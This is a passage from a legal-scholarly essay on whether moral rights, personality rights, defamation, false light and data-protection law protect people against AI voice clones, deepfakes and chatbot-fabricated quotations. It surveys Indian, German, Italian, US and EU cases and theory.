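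A broad notion of performance would also need a limit. If a performance includes a singer's manner of singing as well as what they sang, every tribute act is at risk. Benabou could answer that a human mimic copies no recordings, but then her argument depends on proving what a developer copied. She acknowledges that this is hard to prove, particularly when a replica resembles a performer's repertoire in general. She also discusses proposals for a legal presumption that would shift the burden of proof.

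Jansen reports that Pavis has proposed treating the synthesis of a performance as a form of recording, or adding new rights over the reproduction or synthesis of performances. Jansen objects that this would take performers' rights far from their original purpose and still leave out anyone who is not a performer.

### A new song in a cloned voice

Suppose a clone of a living singer's voice performs a new love song. The song is good and inoffensive, and thousands of listeners believe she sang it. On Pavis's account, she has no integrity claim because nobody has modified any of her performances.

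Benabou's interpretation would help her more. The singer could argue that the developer reproduced her earlier performances without permission, but the reproduction right is an economic right, and her record company may now own it. To use the integrity right, she would still have to show harm to her reputation, at least under the treaties, and a good song may cause none. If the clone sang racist lyrics, the harm would be obvious, and the *Ferrat* decision would give her a respectable argument in France. In both cases, her most basic complaint would be that she never sang the song, and neither treaty gives her a right that covers this.

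Some tools work by voice conversion, in which the user supplies an existing recording and the software replaces the voice while largely keeping the melody, timing and phrasing. Under existing law, the singer on that recording may have a better integrity claim than the singer whose voice is imitated. She performed the parts of the song that were kept, and the user has modified her performance and removed her voice from it. She could ask for credit and, if her reputation suffered, object to the change.

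### A person who has never performed

A private person whose voice someone has cloned from a voicemail greeting is in a worse position. Both treaties define performers as people who act, sing, deliver or otherwise perform literary or artistic works or expressions of folklore, and recording an ordinary greeting does not meet that definition.

Pavis says that teachers, employees and politicians are performers too. The definition gives her some support on teachers and politicians, because a lecture or speech can be a literary work and the speaker delivers it. Under the Beijing Treaty's agreed statements, the speaker may create the work while performing it. The Cour de cassation took a narrower view in a 2008 case about *Être et avoir*, a documentary about a village school. According to Benabou, the court held that a teacher filmed while teaching his class was not playing a role. Jansen argues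 that South African law excludes all unscripted activity.

Benabou's argument does not help private people, because it depends on the value that a replica takes from earlier performances. For them, she prefers personality rights and data protection law to any new property right.

Even a more generous definition would produce odd results. Jansen notes that a performer's skill and professional status are legally irrelevant, so a man who sings a song at a family birthday party may well be a performer of that song. Benabou's interpretation might give him a claim if someone cloned his voice from a video of the party, but not if they cloned it from his voicemail, even though the false words and the damage could be identical.

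### Section 38B in the Indian courts

Section 38B of the Indian Copyright Act, which Parliament added in 2012, gives performers much the same moral rights as the treaties. A performer can restrain, or claim damages for, a distortion, mutilation or other modification of a performance that would harm the performer's reputation. The Act defines performers broadly, including jugglers, snake charmers and people who deliver lectures. But it defines a performance as a presentation "made live", which fits poorly with a software-generated song.

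Arijit Singh, one of India's best-known playback singers (who record songs for films), relied on section 38B in a case that came before Justice R.I. Chagla in July 2024. He pleaded that unauthorised distortion of his performances violated his moral rights. He was suing AI platforms that let users convert speech or recordings into his voice, and he alleged that one of them used a dataset of 456 of his songs. Other defendants sold merchandise with his face on it or used his name to advertise events.

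In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024), the Bombay High Court granted Singh a temporary injunction before hearing the defendants. Justice Chagla found that Singh was a celebrity, that the public could identify him from what the defendants had done, and that they had used his attributes for gain. He held that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates their personality rights. The injunction covered Singh's name, voice, vocal style, manner of singing, image and signature. Chagla mentioned section 38B only when summarising Singh's claims. SpicyIP's *[PART I] Synthetic Singers and Voice Theft* (2024), a post on an Indian intellectual property blog, also notes that the court did not address the moral rights argument.

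Chagla did not reject the argument, since Singh's lawyer pressed only some of his requests at that hearing and kept the rest for later. Still, personality rights were clearly the easier basis for the order, because Chagla did not have to identify a modified performance.

Singh's complaint about GIFs suited section 38B better than the rest of his case, though it had little to do with AI. Two platforms let users make these short, silent clips from videos of his real performances, and he said the clips exposed him to ridicule. This complaint at least concerned existing performances, although section 38B makes an exception for cuts made merely for editing.

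The singer Asha Bhosle made a more ambitious argument in 2025. According to Film Information's *HC Grants Asha Bhosle Temporary Relief in Personality Rights Plea* (2025), she claimed that two American AI platforms had distorted and modified her sound recordings to create a model of her voice. Her argument would avoid Pavis's objection by treating the making of the model as the modification. LatestLaws, a legal news site, reports that she relied on section 38B.

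Justice Arif Doctor of the Bombay High Court heard *Asha Bhosle v. Mayk Inc* on 29 September 2025 and granted a temporary injunction. Accounts differ on the role of moral rights. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the injunction as covering Bhosle's "personality and moral rights". IndiaLaw's *Music Legend Asha Bhosle Sues AI Firm and E-Commerce Sites* goes further, concluding that the court extended section 38B to the digital manipulation of performances.

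The reported reasoning does not support such a strong conclusion. Live Law's *Unauthorised Use Of Celebrity Voice Using AI Tools Violates Rights* (2025) describes the decision as being about personality rights, and the passage on voice tools that LatestLaws quotes is almost identical to Chagla's in the Singh case. According to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle’s personality rights against AI misuse*, Doctor relied on the Singh order and on a Delhi decision about the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, both of which concerned personality rights. The injunction may well protect Bhosle's moral rights, but the decision does not seem to have depended on them. Kumar Sanu, another playback singer, also pleaded moral rights in the Delhi High Court in October 2025, and he too obtained an order protecting his personality rights.

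These were all interim orders, and some of Bhosle's defendants did not appear. Her argument deserves a full hearing, because a model built from her recordings is the closest any of these singers came to showing that a performance was altered. A defendant would answer that the recordings are unchanged and that the public hears only new songs, which Bhosle never performed.

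## Whether a person can be protected as a work is

The integrity right does not cover words or performances that a model invents. One way round this is to argue that the false output distorts the person, and that the law should protect a person against distortion as it protects a poem. The argument has three premises:

1. The law protects a work against distortion because the work expresses its author's personality.
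2. A person's public self (the character that others know from the person's words, conduct, face and voice) expresses that personality at least as directly.
3. Whoever distorts something that expresses a personality wrongs the person whose personality it is.

If all three are true, the quotations that Ars Technica printed wronged Scott Shambaugh in much the same way as ABC's cuts wronged Monty Python. The comparison is attractive because an author may have moral rights in a jingle that took an afternoon to write and that the author hardly cares about, whereas people keep their voices and reputations for life.

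### Personality in Kant and Hegel

The claim that a work expresses its author's personality comes from nineteenth-century jurists, who took the word "personality" from Immanuel Kant and Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel. In a 1785 essay on the unauthorised reprinting of books, Kant treated a book as the author's speech to the public, which the publisher delivers in the author's name. *In defence of honour?* (Carnegy-Arbuthnott, 2023) quotes his view that the author has an inalienable right "always himself to speak through anyone else". Kant did not object to an editor who reworked a book so heavily that it was no longer the author's, provided the editor published it under their own name.

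In his account of property, Hegel used "personality" to mean a person's awareness of being a free will, apart from any particular tastes or talents. People make that will real, and get others to recognise it, by claiming external things as their own. They can sell those things because they are external, but they cannot sell their personality. Anyone who applies this to books has to explain why an author who sells the copyright keeps any rights. Justin Hughes, a modern legal scholar who follows Hegel, answers that authors can part with copies without giving up part of themselves as long as the public still knows who made the work and nobody changes it without their approval.

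Both philosophers understood personality as what makes someone a moral agent, not as the qualities that distinguish Byron from other poets. Everybody therefore has it, including people who have never written anything.

André Morillot, who gave the moral right its name in France, thought that a work existed complete in the author's mind and that its published form was an extension of the author's person. In Germany, Josef Kohler and Karl Gareis derived authors' rights from more general rights that all people have in their own person. Arguing that people should be protected because works are therefore reverses the original reasoning. If Kohler and Gareis were right, protection for people does not need to be based on protection for works.

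### Simon's objection

In 2025 the legal scholar David Simon argued that neither these writers nor their successors had explained their central idea. He divided the theory into four claims: an author has a personality, the author puts it into a work by creating the work, this produces a special relation between author and work, and that relation gives the author interests that moral rights should protect.

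Simon objects to the claim about having a personality because nobody has defined "personality" well enough to say what the author has. If it is whatever distinguishes humans from animals, every author puts the same thing into every work. If it is the traits that distinguish one person from another, people also express those in their houses and gardens, and no moral right stops the next owner from digging up the garden. He also argues that the special relation, even if it exists, doesn't justify legal rights, because other people may want to adapt the work and may be putting their own personalities into the result.

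Simon proposes starting from the personal interests that civil law already protects, and he thinks reputation fits moral rights best. But the law is cautious about injuries to feelings and standing, and usually requires an objective measure of harm and a close connection between the wrongful act and the person. In the United States, someone who loses a family heirloom through another person's carelessness cannot recover for its sentimental value, and a defamation claim needs a false statement of fact about the claimant. The integrity right fits these requirements badly because it concerns what others do with a work. When Ozzy Osbourne objected to Kanye West sampling his music, Simon saw little reason to give him a special right, since listeners know that West's song is not Osbourne's. The complaint would be stronger if the audience took the altered message for the author's own.

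Simon's criticism seriously weakens the first premise but does little harm to the people the analogy was meant to help. A fabricated quotation meets both of the law's usual conditions more easily than an altered sculpture does, because it amounts to a statement that the person said these words, and a court can investigate whether they did. Simon writes about authors and does not draw this conclusion himself. He also stops short of endorsing moral rights based on reputation, because free speech and other people's creativity count against them. Reputation would also be a weak basis for a claim by someone misquoted as saying something harmless.

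### Kwall's constructed persona

Kwall (2001) offers an American version of the analogy in *Preserving Personality and Reputational Interests of Constructed Personas Through Moral Rights*. She argues that a celebrity's "constructed persona" is an original work of authorship, and tangible enough for copyright to protect. The persona would then be a "writing", the US Constitution's term for what Congress may protect by copyright, so Congress could give celebrities moral rights in their personas.

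Kwall aims to protect people whose livelihoods depend on the integrity of their personas from unwarranted commercial exploitation. She also sees an advantage for free speech, because copyright has limiting doctrines, such as fair use, that courts could apply when weighing the injury to the celebrity against the public's interest in access.

Copyright law gives some support to the idea of protecting a persona as a work. American courts protect well-defined fictional characters such as James Bond, and some stars are at least as recognisable. But a persona, unlike Bond, can misrepresent a real person. If a politician has built an image as a devoted husband, a true report of an affair may damage that image more than any fake. A right to the integrity of a persona would therefore need an exception for true statements. With that exception, it would look much more like a right against false statements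 than a right in a work.

### Who makes a public self

Critics of publicity rights have long objected that a star's own labour accounts for only part of a marketable image, since studios, publicists, journalists and fans also contribute. Applying copyright's authorship rules to personas could produce strange results. In the United States, an employer is the legal author of what employees create in their jobs, so a film studio that invented a young actor's name, life story and manner might have a better claim to the persona than the actor. Recording a person's life can also give someone else the copyright, as when a biographer is the author of a biography regardless of what its subject thinks of it. Heymann observes in *How to Write a Life* that fixing something in tangible form creates an author who did not exist before, and whose rights may conflict with other people's.

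A defender of the analogy can reply that novels have many sources too. *Authors in Disguise* (Kwall, 2007) describes how Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault made scholars doubt that works come from a single author. If borrowing does not stop a novelist from being an author, it is not obvious why it should stop a celebrity from being one.

But a novelist usually settles the text before readers argue about it, whereas a public self keeps changing with every interview and scandal. Simon takes a similar view of authors in his dissertation, *Moral Rights in Copyright Law*. He argues that an author's "social self" develops through interaction between the author, the work and other people, and that the author is only one of those who negotiate it. He therefore supports narrower moral rights than most of their defenders want.

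Political opponents are entitled to help shape a person's public self. The People's Party may claim that Begoña Gómez owes her university chair to her husband, and she may deny it. Its video instead had a replica of her make the claim. Both the claim and the video could change what people think of her, so the idea of a distorted public self does not distinguish them. The important difference is that somebody else spoke for her in the video.

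Kwall's argument also leaves out people who have built no persona. A person whose voice a stranger clones from a voicemail greeting has made an impression on friends and colleagues, but has not composed it as an original work. If the threshold for a work were low enough to include ordinary manners, the word "work" would add nothing. A higher threshold would give people who cultivate an image better protection than people who prefer to be left alone. In 1999 the legal scholar Haemmerli noted that the analogy with created works left the right of publicity open to attack, and she proposed basing the right on Kantian autonomy instead.

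### De Ruiter's claim to one's face and voice

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues that the distinctive wrong is using digital data representing someone's face or voice to portray them in ways they would refuse. Her argument relies on neither a work nor a persona. She does not think deepfakes are wrong in themselves, since the same technology can restore speech to people who have lost their voices to illness. She judges a particular deepfake by whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended.

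De Ruiter begins with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. But Kant identifies the self mainly with the mind and will, so his account does not explain why a fake of someone's face is so disturbing. To explain this, she draws on writing about face transplants and on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people *are* their bodies and do not merely have them. A woman called Kate, who had found her face in a pornographic deepfake, described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" De Ruiter explains that people find it hard to dissociate themselves from their own moving face, even when they know the footage is false.

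She also uses the term "persona plagiarism", borrowed from Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson. The maker of a deepfake takes someone's identity and attributes to them words or acts that are not theirs, whereas an ordinary plagiarist takes someone's words without naming them. Making a deepfake is therefore very close to false attribution.

De Ruiter calls the resulting claim a right to digital self-representation. The right covers only realistic uses of a person's image and voice, and it does not let people dictate how others portray them. It therefore does not cover an invented sentence in a news article, although that might also be wrong under her Kantian reasoning.

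*Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) objects that her account explains only the wrong of distributing a deepfake, because a fake that nobody else sees cannot affect a person's social identity. That is a fair criticism of what she says about social identity, but her Kantian point still holds, since someone who makes a pornographic fake for private use still treats the person as a mere means.

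### Honour as standing

The Berne Convention mentions the author's honour as well as reputation, so honour might provide the justification that personality does not. But honour in the traditional sense depends on a community's norms, which may be unjust. Carnegy-Arbuthnott points out that in a puritanical society, protection against false rumours of promiscuity does little for someone who wants to have lovers without the stigma.

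She redefines honour as a person's equal standing to help shape those norms. Where copyright law treats works as the expression of identifiable individuals, publishing is one way to help shape them. If wealthier people could buy works and present them as their own contributions, they would gain influence and the authors would lose it. An altered work that still carries its author's name misrepresents what the author contributed.

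Carnegy-Arbuthnott does not think every possible society must have moral rights. If everyone had to publish anonymously, authors would have no obvious ground for complaint under Kant's theory. She concludes that, on the Kantian view, the integrity right depends on attribution. Publishing an altered text under the author's name is a form of compelled speech, but publishing it without the name may wrong nobody.

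She writes about works, but much of her argument also applies to fabricated quotations, without any appeal to a persona. An economist falsely credited with a mild opinion on interest rates may lose no esteem, but someone else has decided what the economist contributes to the debate. Any misrepresentation meets her condition about naming. The argument is weaker for a fake love song, which probably does little to shape social norms.

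### Speaking in someone else's name

Suppose the integrity right protects an interest in not having others speak in one's name without permission, rather than anything to do with the author's personality. Kirkpatrick defends a similar interest, in being the sole author of what is done in one's name, and attributes it even to people who care little about their public image. In the paper's example, a man owes someone £50, but before he can pay, the creditor steals his chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. The creditor is owed the money but has no authority to write the cheque. A quotation that a chatbot invents can likewise wrong a person even if it matches their published views perfectly.

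Kirkpatrick defines the right itself more narrowly, as a right against "algorithmic conscription", meaning the use of someone's biometric data to generate synthetic performances. This right does not restrict painters and caricaturists, because they interpret a person through their own skill. But the forged cheque involves no biometric data, and neither do the sentences that Ars Technica attributed to Shambaugh. The interest in authorship supports a wider right than Kirkpatrick's.

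It also explains some of the decided integrity cases. ABC presented its own version of the sketches as Monty Python's. Jean Ferrat could say that a compilation with pro-Nazi songs suggested he was willing to appear on it. Michael Snow's case is harder, because shoppers who saw Christmas ribbons on his geese probably did not think he had tied them. If someone altered a work and published it without a name, its author would have no claim on this basis, although French law might well provide one.

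The analogy therefore holds only in a weaker form. Publishing a distorted work under its author's name is one way of speaking for someone without permission, and fabricating a quotation is a more direct way. People deserve protection because of this shared wrong, not because they resemble works. Fame and creative skill do not matter, so the person whose voicemail greeting was cloned has the same basic claim as a singer. That claim is close to the right against false attribution, but it does not require a "work". Some legal systems already protect a person's identity without requiring one.

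Chatbots that imitate a particular person raise the same issue on a larger scale, because every answer puts new words in that person's mouth. In *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, Young (2026) proposes a presumptive moral right against unauthorised interactive simulations, arguing that lawful access to information about a person does not include permission to build a responsive substitute for them. The right would not restrict private imagination, and strong reasons such as satire or medical training could outweigh it.

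A person's interest in not having others speak in their name is weakest when a replica is clearly labelled, because a labelled video does not present the scene as one the actor really played. Kirkpatrick thinks a disclaimer does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. But a cheque openly marked as an imitation does not commit anyone's money. If the actor still objects to a labelled video, her better argument is de Ruiter's, which concerns the use of her face and voice and can apply even when no viewer is deceived.

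## Personality rights, defamation and false light

German and Italian courts let people object to words falsely ascribed to them without having to identify a work or show that their name has market value. English and American courts usually treat the same facts as defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The difference matters most when the false words do not damage the person's reputation.

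### Invented and altered statements in German law

Germany's Federal Court of Justice first recognised a general right of personality in 1954, according to the University of Greifswald's lecture notes *Äußerungsrecht* (2025). In 1952, a lawyer had written to a newspaper on behalf of Hjalmar Schacht, who had been Hitler's economics minister, to demand a correction. The newspaper cut the letter and printed it among its readers' letters, as though the lawyer had been offering his own opinion. The court decided in the lawyer's favour, relying on the constitution's articles on human dignity and the free development of personality.

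The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional Complaint of Publishing Company "Die Welt" and Mr. K.-H. V* (1973), usually called *Soraya*, concerned a fabricated interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. In April 1961 an illustrated weekly ran a front-page story that purported to be the transcript of a conversation with her about her private life. A freelance journalist had invented it, and the publisher had not checked it. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 marks.

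The publisher did not dispute Soraya's right of personality but objected to paying her, because the Civil Code allowed money for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it, and no statute did so for injuries to personality. The Constitutional Court upheld the award, reasoning that judges may develop the law from the constitutional order as a whole where the written rules are incomplete. The Federal Court of Justice had limited such awards to substantial injuries caused by sufficiently blameworthy conduct, and it wanted potential violators to know that they would have to pay for such conduct.

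The invented interview with Soraya intruded on her private life, which the right already protected. An invented political remark is a harder case, and the Federal Constitutional Court faced one in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980), known as *Eppler*. Erhard Eppler led the Social Democrats in Baden-Württemberg. For the 1976 state election, the rival Christian Democrats gave their speakers a model speech claiming that he wanted to test how much strain the economy could take. Eppler denied ever saying this, in those words or any others.

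The court accepted that the remark was not dishonourable and had nothing to do with his private life. But it held that words falsely ascribed to a person can still infringe the right of personality if they impair the person's "self-defined social image". People should be able to decide how they present themselves to others, including whether and how to share their own statements. The standard is therefore the claimant's view of themselves, because judges who compared the remark with the claimant's public image would be defining that image in the claimant's place.

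Eppler still lost. The lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark, and the Constitutional Court agreed that he had to prove he had not. It softened this rule by requiring the other side to specify when, how and to whom he had allegedly made it, so that he had something definite to refute. Anyone who publishes a quotation that a chatbot invented would have trouble meeting that requirement, because the person quoted never said it.

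The same judges issued the Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) on the same day. After terrorists murdered the president of Berlin's Court of Appeal in 1974, a television commentator accused intellectuals of preparing the ground for violence. He said the novelist Heinrich Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap" and accused it of pursuing the terrorists "in a merciless hunt". Böll sued for 100,000 marks, and an appeal court awarded him 40,000.

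The Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision. It conceded that the "dungheap" quotation was untrue but considered the others accurate enough, because an average listener could reasonably have understood Böll's ambiguous statements that way. The Constitutional Court rejected this test. It reasoned that a quotation has the force of a fact, so a critic who misquotes someone makes that person testify against himself. Critics may interpret an ambiguous statement, but they must make clear that the interpretation is theirs. The court held that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, because quoting correctly is not a serious burden.

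Peter Vandermeersch explained the false quotations in his newsletter by saying he had presented as quotations what he should have paraphrased, which is almost exactly what *Böll* forbids. The rule remains in use, and the Federal Constitutional Court repeated it in 2012 when it turned down a complaint by the former newsreader Eva Herman. The Federal Court of Justice had earlier found that a newspaper's account of her remarks was not a misquotation.

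It is less clear whether German law covers an invented quotation that the person would happily have said. The formula in *Eppler* requires an impairment of the person's self-defined image, and a quotation that fits that image may not impair it. But the court's reasoning about a person's freedom to decide whether to speak at all also applies to words the person agrees with. Even a successful claim will seldom bring money. *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, says that injunctions are the usual remedy and that courts may consider damages for commercial uses or particularly serious violations.

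According to the survey, publishing a dead person's image requires the consent of close relatives for ten years after the death. After that, the constitutional protection of dignity still covers grave distortions, such as the forged Nolde watercolours. In Spain the protection lasts 80 years, whereas in France, as Benabou notes, personality rights normally end at death.

### Italy's right to personal identity

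Italian judges first clearly recognised a right to personal identity in 1974. During a referendum campaign, opponents of divorce had put a photograph of a man and a woman on a poster, although both supported the right to divorce. A court in Rome found that the poster had misrepresented their opinions.

The leading case concerned Umberto Veronesi, a well-known cancer specialist. A cigarette manufacturer took some of his remarks about smoking from an interview and used them in an advertisement written to look like editorial content. Pino (2006), in *Il diritto all'identità personale ieri e oggi*, emphasises that Veronesi really had spoken the words. The new context distorted them by making a cancer doctor seem to recommend a brand of cigarettes.

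The lower courts had treated this as a misuse of Veronesi's name. In 1985 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, instead based its decision on identity, which covers a person's moral, political, intellectual and professional character as a whole, whereas a name identifies someone for legal purposes and a picture shows what they look like. It reasoned that everyone has an interest in not seeing that character altered or misrepresented in public. Pino adds that the ascribed opinions need not be offensive or unlawful, only different from those the person holds.

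The Italian court protected identity as others know it, or could know it with ordinary care, and as it appears from concrete and unambiguous circumstances, not simply as the claimant sees himself. A judge can therefore compare the false words with what the claimant has said and done. This test is easier to apply than the German one, and claimants will find it harder to use the right to improve their public image. But people who have kept their opinions to themselves may have little evidence to give the judge.

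A second weakness of the Italian right is that quotations invented by language models tend to fit a person's published views, and so may leave the person's identity intact. An economist's claim therefore becomes weaker as a model gets better at imitating the economist's opinions. The right is more useful against misleading collages of real remarks, such as the Paxton advertisement about James Talarico.

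Pino suggests a different constitutional basis for the right, which would close part of this gap. Italian courts usually derive it from the constitution's guarantee of the full development of the person. He prefers to base it on freedom of expression, which includes the freedom not to express an idea and to be recognised as the author of one's own ideas only. On that view, whether the person chose to say the invented sentence should matter far more than whether it is plausible.

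### Defamation and *Masson*

The usual claim in common-law countries is defamation, which is narrower than a personality right. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a statement that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, explains that hurt feelings are not enough and that the claimant cannot rely only on the words' tendency to do damage. American claimants must also prove fault. For public figures this means "actual malice", a misleading term for knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was.

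The US Supreme Court applied these rules to altered quotations in *Masson v New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Her articles quoted him as calling himself "an intellectual gigolo". The phrase was not on the tapes, though he had said that senior analysts thought him too junior to be seen with.

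Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that a false quotation can injure a person in two ways. It can contain a false assertion, as when a politician appears to admit to a crime he did not commit. It can also make the person seem unpleasant simply for having said it, whether or not the words are true. Because journalists routinely tidy up speech, the Court held that a deliberate alteration shows knowledge of falsity only if it materially changes the meaning.

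Malcolm had also quoted Masson as saying that he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", when on the tape he said that he just liked it. The Court did not consider this a material change. It let a jury consider five other passages, including the gigolo remark. In 1994 the jury decided against Masson because he had not proved actual malice.

The Supreme Court and the German Constitutional Court rejected almost the same defence. The American appeals court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said, much as the Federal Court of Justice had protected defensible readings of Böll. Both higher courts thought that readers expect more than an interpretation from words in quotation marks. But Böll could bring a claim based only on his right to his own words, while Masson had to show that the words damaged his reputation and that Malcolm knew or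 suspected they were false. If a reporter in the United States invents a sensible remark about interest rates and attributes it to an economist, the economist has no defamation claim, even if the invention was deliberate.

### False light and flattering falsehoods

American law has a second claim, called false light. In its standard form, the defendant must publicise something that places the claimant before the public in a false light. The portrayal must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have known that it was false or recklessly disregarded the risk. The words need not be defamatory. The legal scholar William Prosser described the claim in 1960 and traced it back to Byron's injunction against the spurious poems. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a magazine that prints an inferior poem under a famous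 poet's name. The magazine may be liable even if the poem is not bad enough to be libellous.

A mild misquotation would seldom be highly offensive, as false light requires, and a claim over a falsely attributed poem would be much weaker if the poem were good. False light also requires publicity, which means communication to the public or to a large number of people, so a chatbot's answer to one user would not qualify.

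A young readers' biography of the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn invented conversations and thoughts for him and exaggerated his war record. Spahn won an injunction and $10,000 in the New York courts in the 1960s, although the book made him look better than he was. He relied on a New York statute about using a person's name or picture for trade, so the decision does not establish a general right to reject praise.

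In *Jews for Jesus v Rapp* (2008), a Christian missionary organisation's newsletter had reported that Edith Rapp, who was Jewish, had accepted Jesus, which she denied. The Florida Supreme Court declined to recognise false light because the claim overlapped too much with defamation. It allowed Rapp to argue that, although the newsletter's readers would have welcomed the news, the report was defamatory in the eyes of a substantial and respectable minority. Texas, Minnesota and Colorado have also rejected false light, so an American's protection against offensive but non-defamatory falsehoods depends on the state.

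### Defamation by chatbot

An Australian mayor was the first to threaten a defamation claim over a chatbot's answer, after ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal. He later dropped the claim. Bosher writes that formal legal action has yet to follow, overlooking several American suits, the first of which reached judgment in 2025.

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun website, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he supplied only a link, it first said it could not open the page, then produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl confirmed within about an hour and a half that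 the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before trial, on several independent grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and contradicted itself. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence, since he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and holding OpenAI liable merely because it knew its models made mistakes would have been liability without fault. Finally, she found that Walters was a public figure who could not show actual malice, and he had admitted that he lost nothing.

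This is a weak precedent for developers because the only reader did not believe the answer. In December 2025, by contrast, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after taking as fact a Google AI summary that wrongly described him as a sex offender.

Other American claimants have alleged concrete harm. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts after an AI summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over chatbot answers that placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and settled in August 2025. That October he sued Google over invented allegations of sexual assault. Neither suit against Google had produced a ruling on the merits by the end of 2025. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after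 Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name, but he never got a public ruling because a federal judge sent the case to arbitration in 2024.

All these claimants complained of accusations. Walters, for instance, would have had no case if ChatGPT had falsely praised his management of the foundation's finances.

### German rulings on AI statements and cloned voices

German courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible for what their software publishes. In September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok's account on X had posted that Campact, a campaigning organisation, was funded by taxpayers. Campact said it relied on donations. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it appeared on an account xAI ran, even though software had written it.

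The injunction stopped a false assertion about Campact, but the same reasoning should apply to an invented quotation. Under *Eppler*, a human claimant would not have to show that the quotation was damaging. The Hamburg court's approach to responsibility differs sharply from Judge Cason's. Claimants seeking an injunction in Germany generally do not have to prove fault, whereas Walters, who sought damages, did.

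In August 2025, the Regional Court Berlin II ruled in favour of Manfred Lehmann, who has dubbed Bruce Willis into German for decades. A YouTuber had used a synthetic voice that sounded like Lehmann's in two videos that mocked the government and promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The court held that the right of personality includes a right to one's own voice, and that imitating a voice with AI is no different from hiring a human impersonator. Listeners could believe that Lehmann had agreed to take part. The court awarded him 4,000 euros, the fee it thought he could have charged for a licence.

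That calculation suits a professional whose voice has a going rate. A private person can object to a clone on the same principle, but could hardly claim a licence fee. They would have to rely on an injunction, or show an injury serious enough for damages of the kind awarded in *Soraya*.

### False statements as inaccurate personal data

European data-protection law gives people a way to challenge false output without having to show harm to their reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, but the story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

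The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate. In it, noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. ChatGPT had stopped producing the story after it gained web search, but noyb argued that the false data could remain inside the model. By the end of 2025, no regulator had published a decision.

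A disclaimer helps a company much less under the GDPR than it did in Georgia, where Judge Cason relied on OpenAI's warnings in deciding that Riehl could not reasonably have believed the answer. Under the GDPR it does not matter whether anybody believed the answer, and noyb contends that a company cannot avoid its duty of accuracy by telling users that its product makes mistakes.

In 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. A wrong date of birth does not injure anyone's honour, but it is still inaccurate personal data. By the same logic, so is a flattering sentence that a chatbot wrongly attributes to an economist.

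The main difficulty is deciding whether the model itself has to be corrected or only its answers. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because it contains only statistical relationships between pieces of words. On that view, a person can demand correction of an answer but not of the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious that December and said the question had to be examined model by model. If Hamburg is right, a company could comply by filtering the output, but a slightly different prompt might bring back a false quotation.

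Courts have also extended the GDPR to websites that host other people's posts. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held an online marketplace responsible for an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. But the GDPR does not protect the dead, and it requires member states to make exemptions for journalism, which would complicate a claim against a news site like Ars Technica.

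Pino argued in 2006 that Italy's data-protection legislation, which expressly protects personal identity, had left the judge-made right to personal identity with no independent role. That seems too broad, because data protection generally doesn't cover spoken words that nobody files or processes automatically, such as a politician's misquotation of an opponent in a speech.

### Proposals for a British personality right

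English law has no general right in one's own image or voice. Section 84 covers false authorship only where there is a work, and defamation requires serious harm. The data-protection rules resemble the EU's. In *Saving 'Souls'?*, Moosavian (2026) thinks judges could fill much of the gap with the existing claim for misuse of private information.

A claim for misuse of private information has two stages. The claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court then weighs privacy against freedom of expression. Since English courts already apply the claim to false written information, Moosavian argues that they logically have to extend it to false video. Judges would first have to decide how far to follow the European Court of Human Rights, which protects a person's image more strongly than English courts have. She also wants them to consider whether a deepfake is satirical,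 hateful or clearly fictional. Her proposal would help the targets of sexual deepfakes most. It would probably do nothing for an economist misquoted on interest rates, because a professional opinion is not private.

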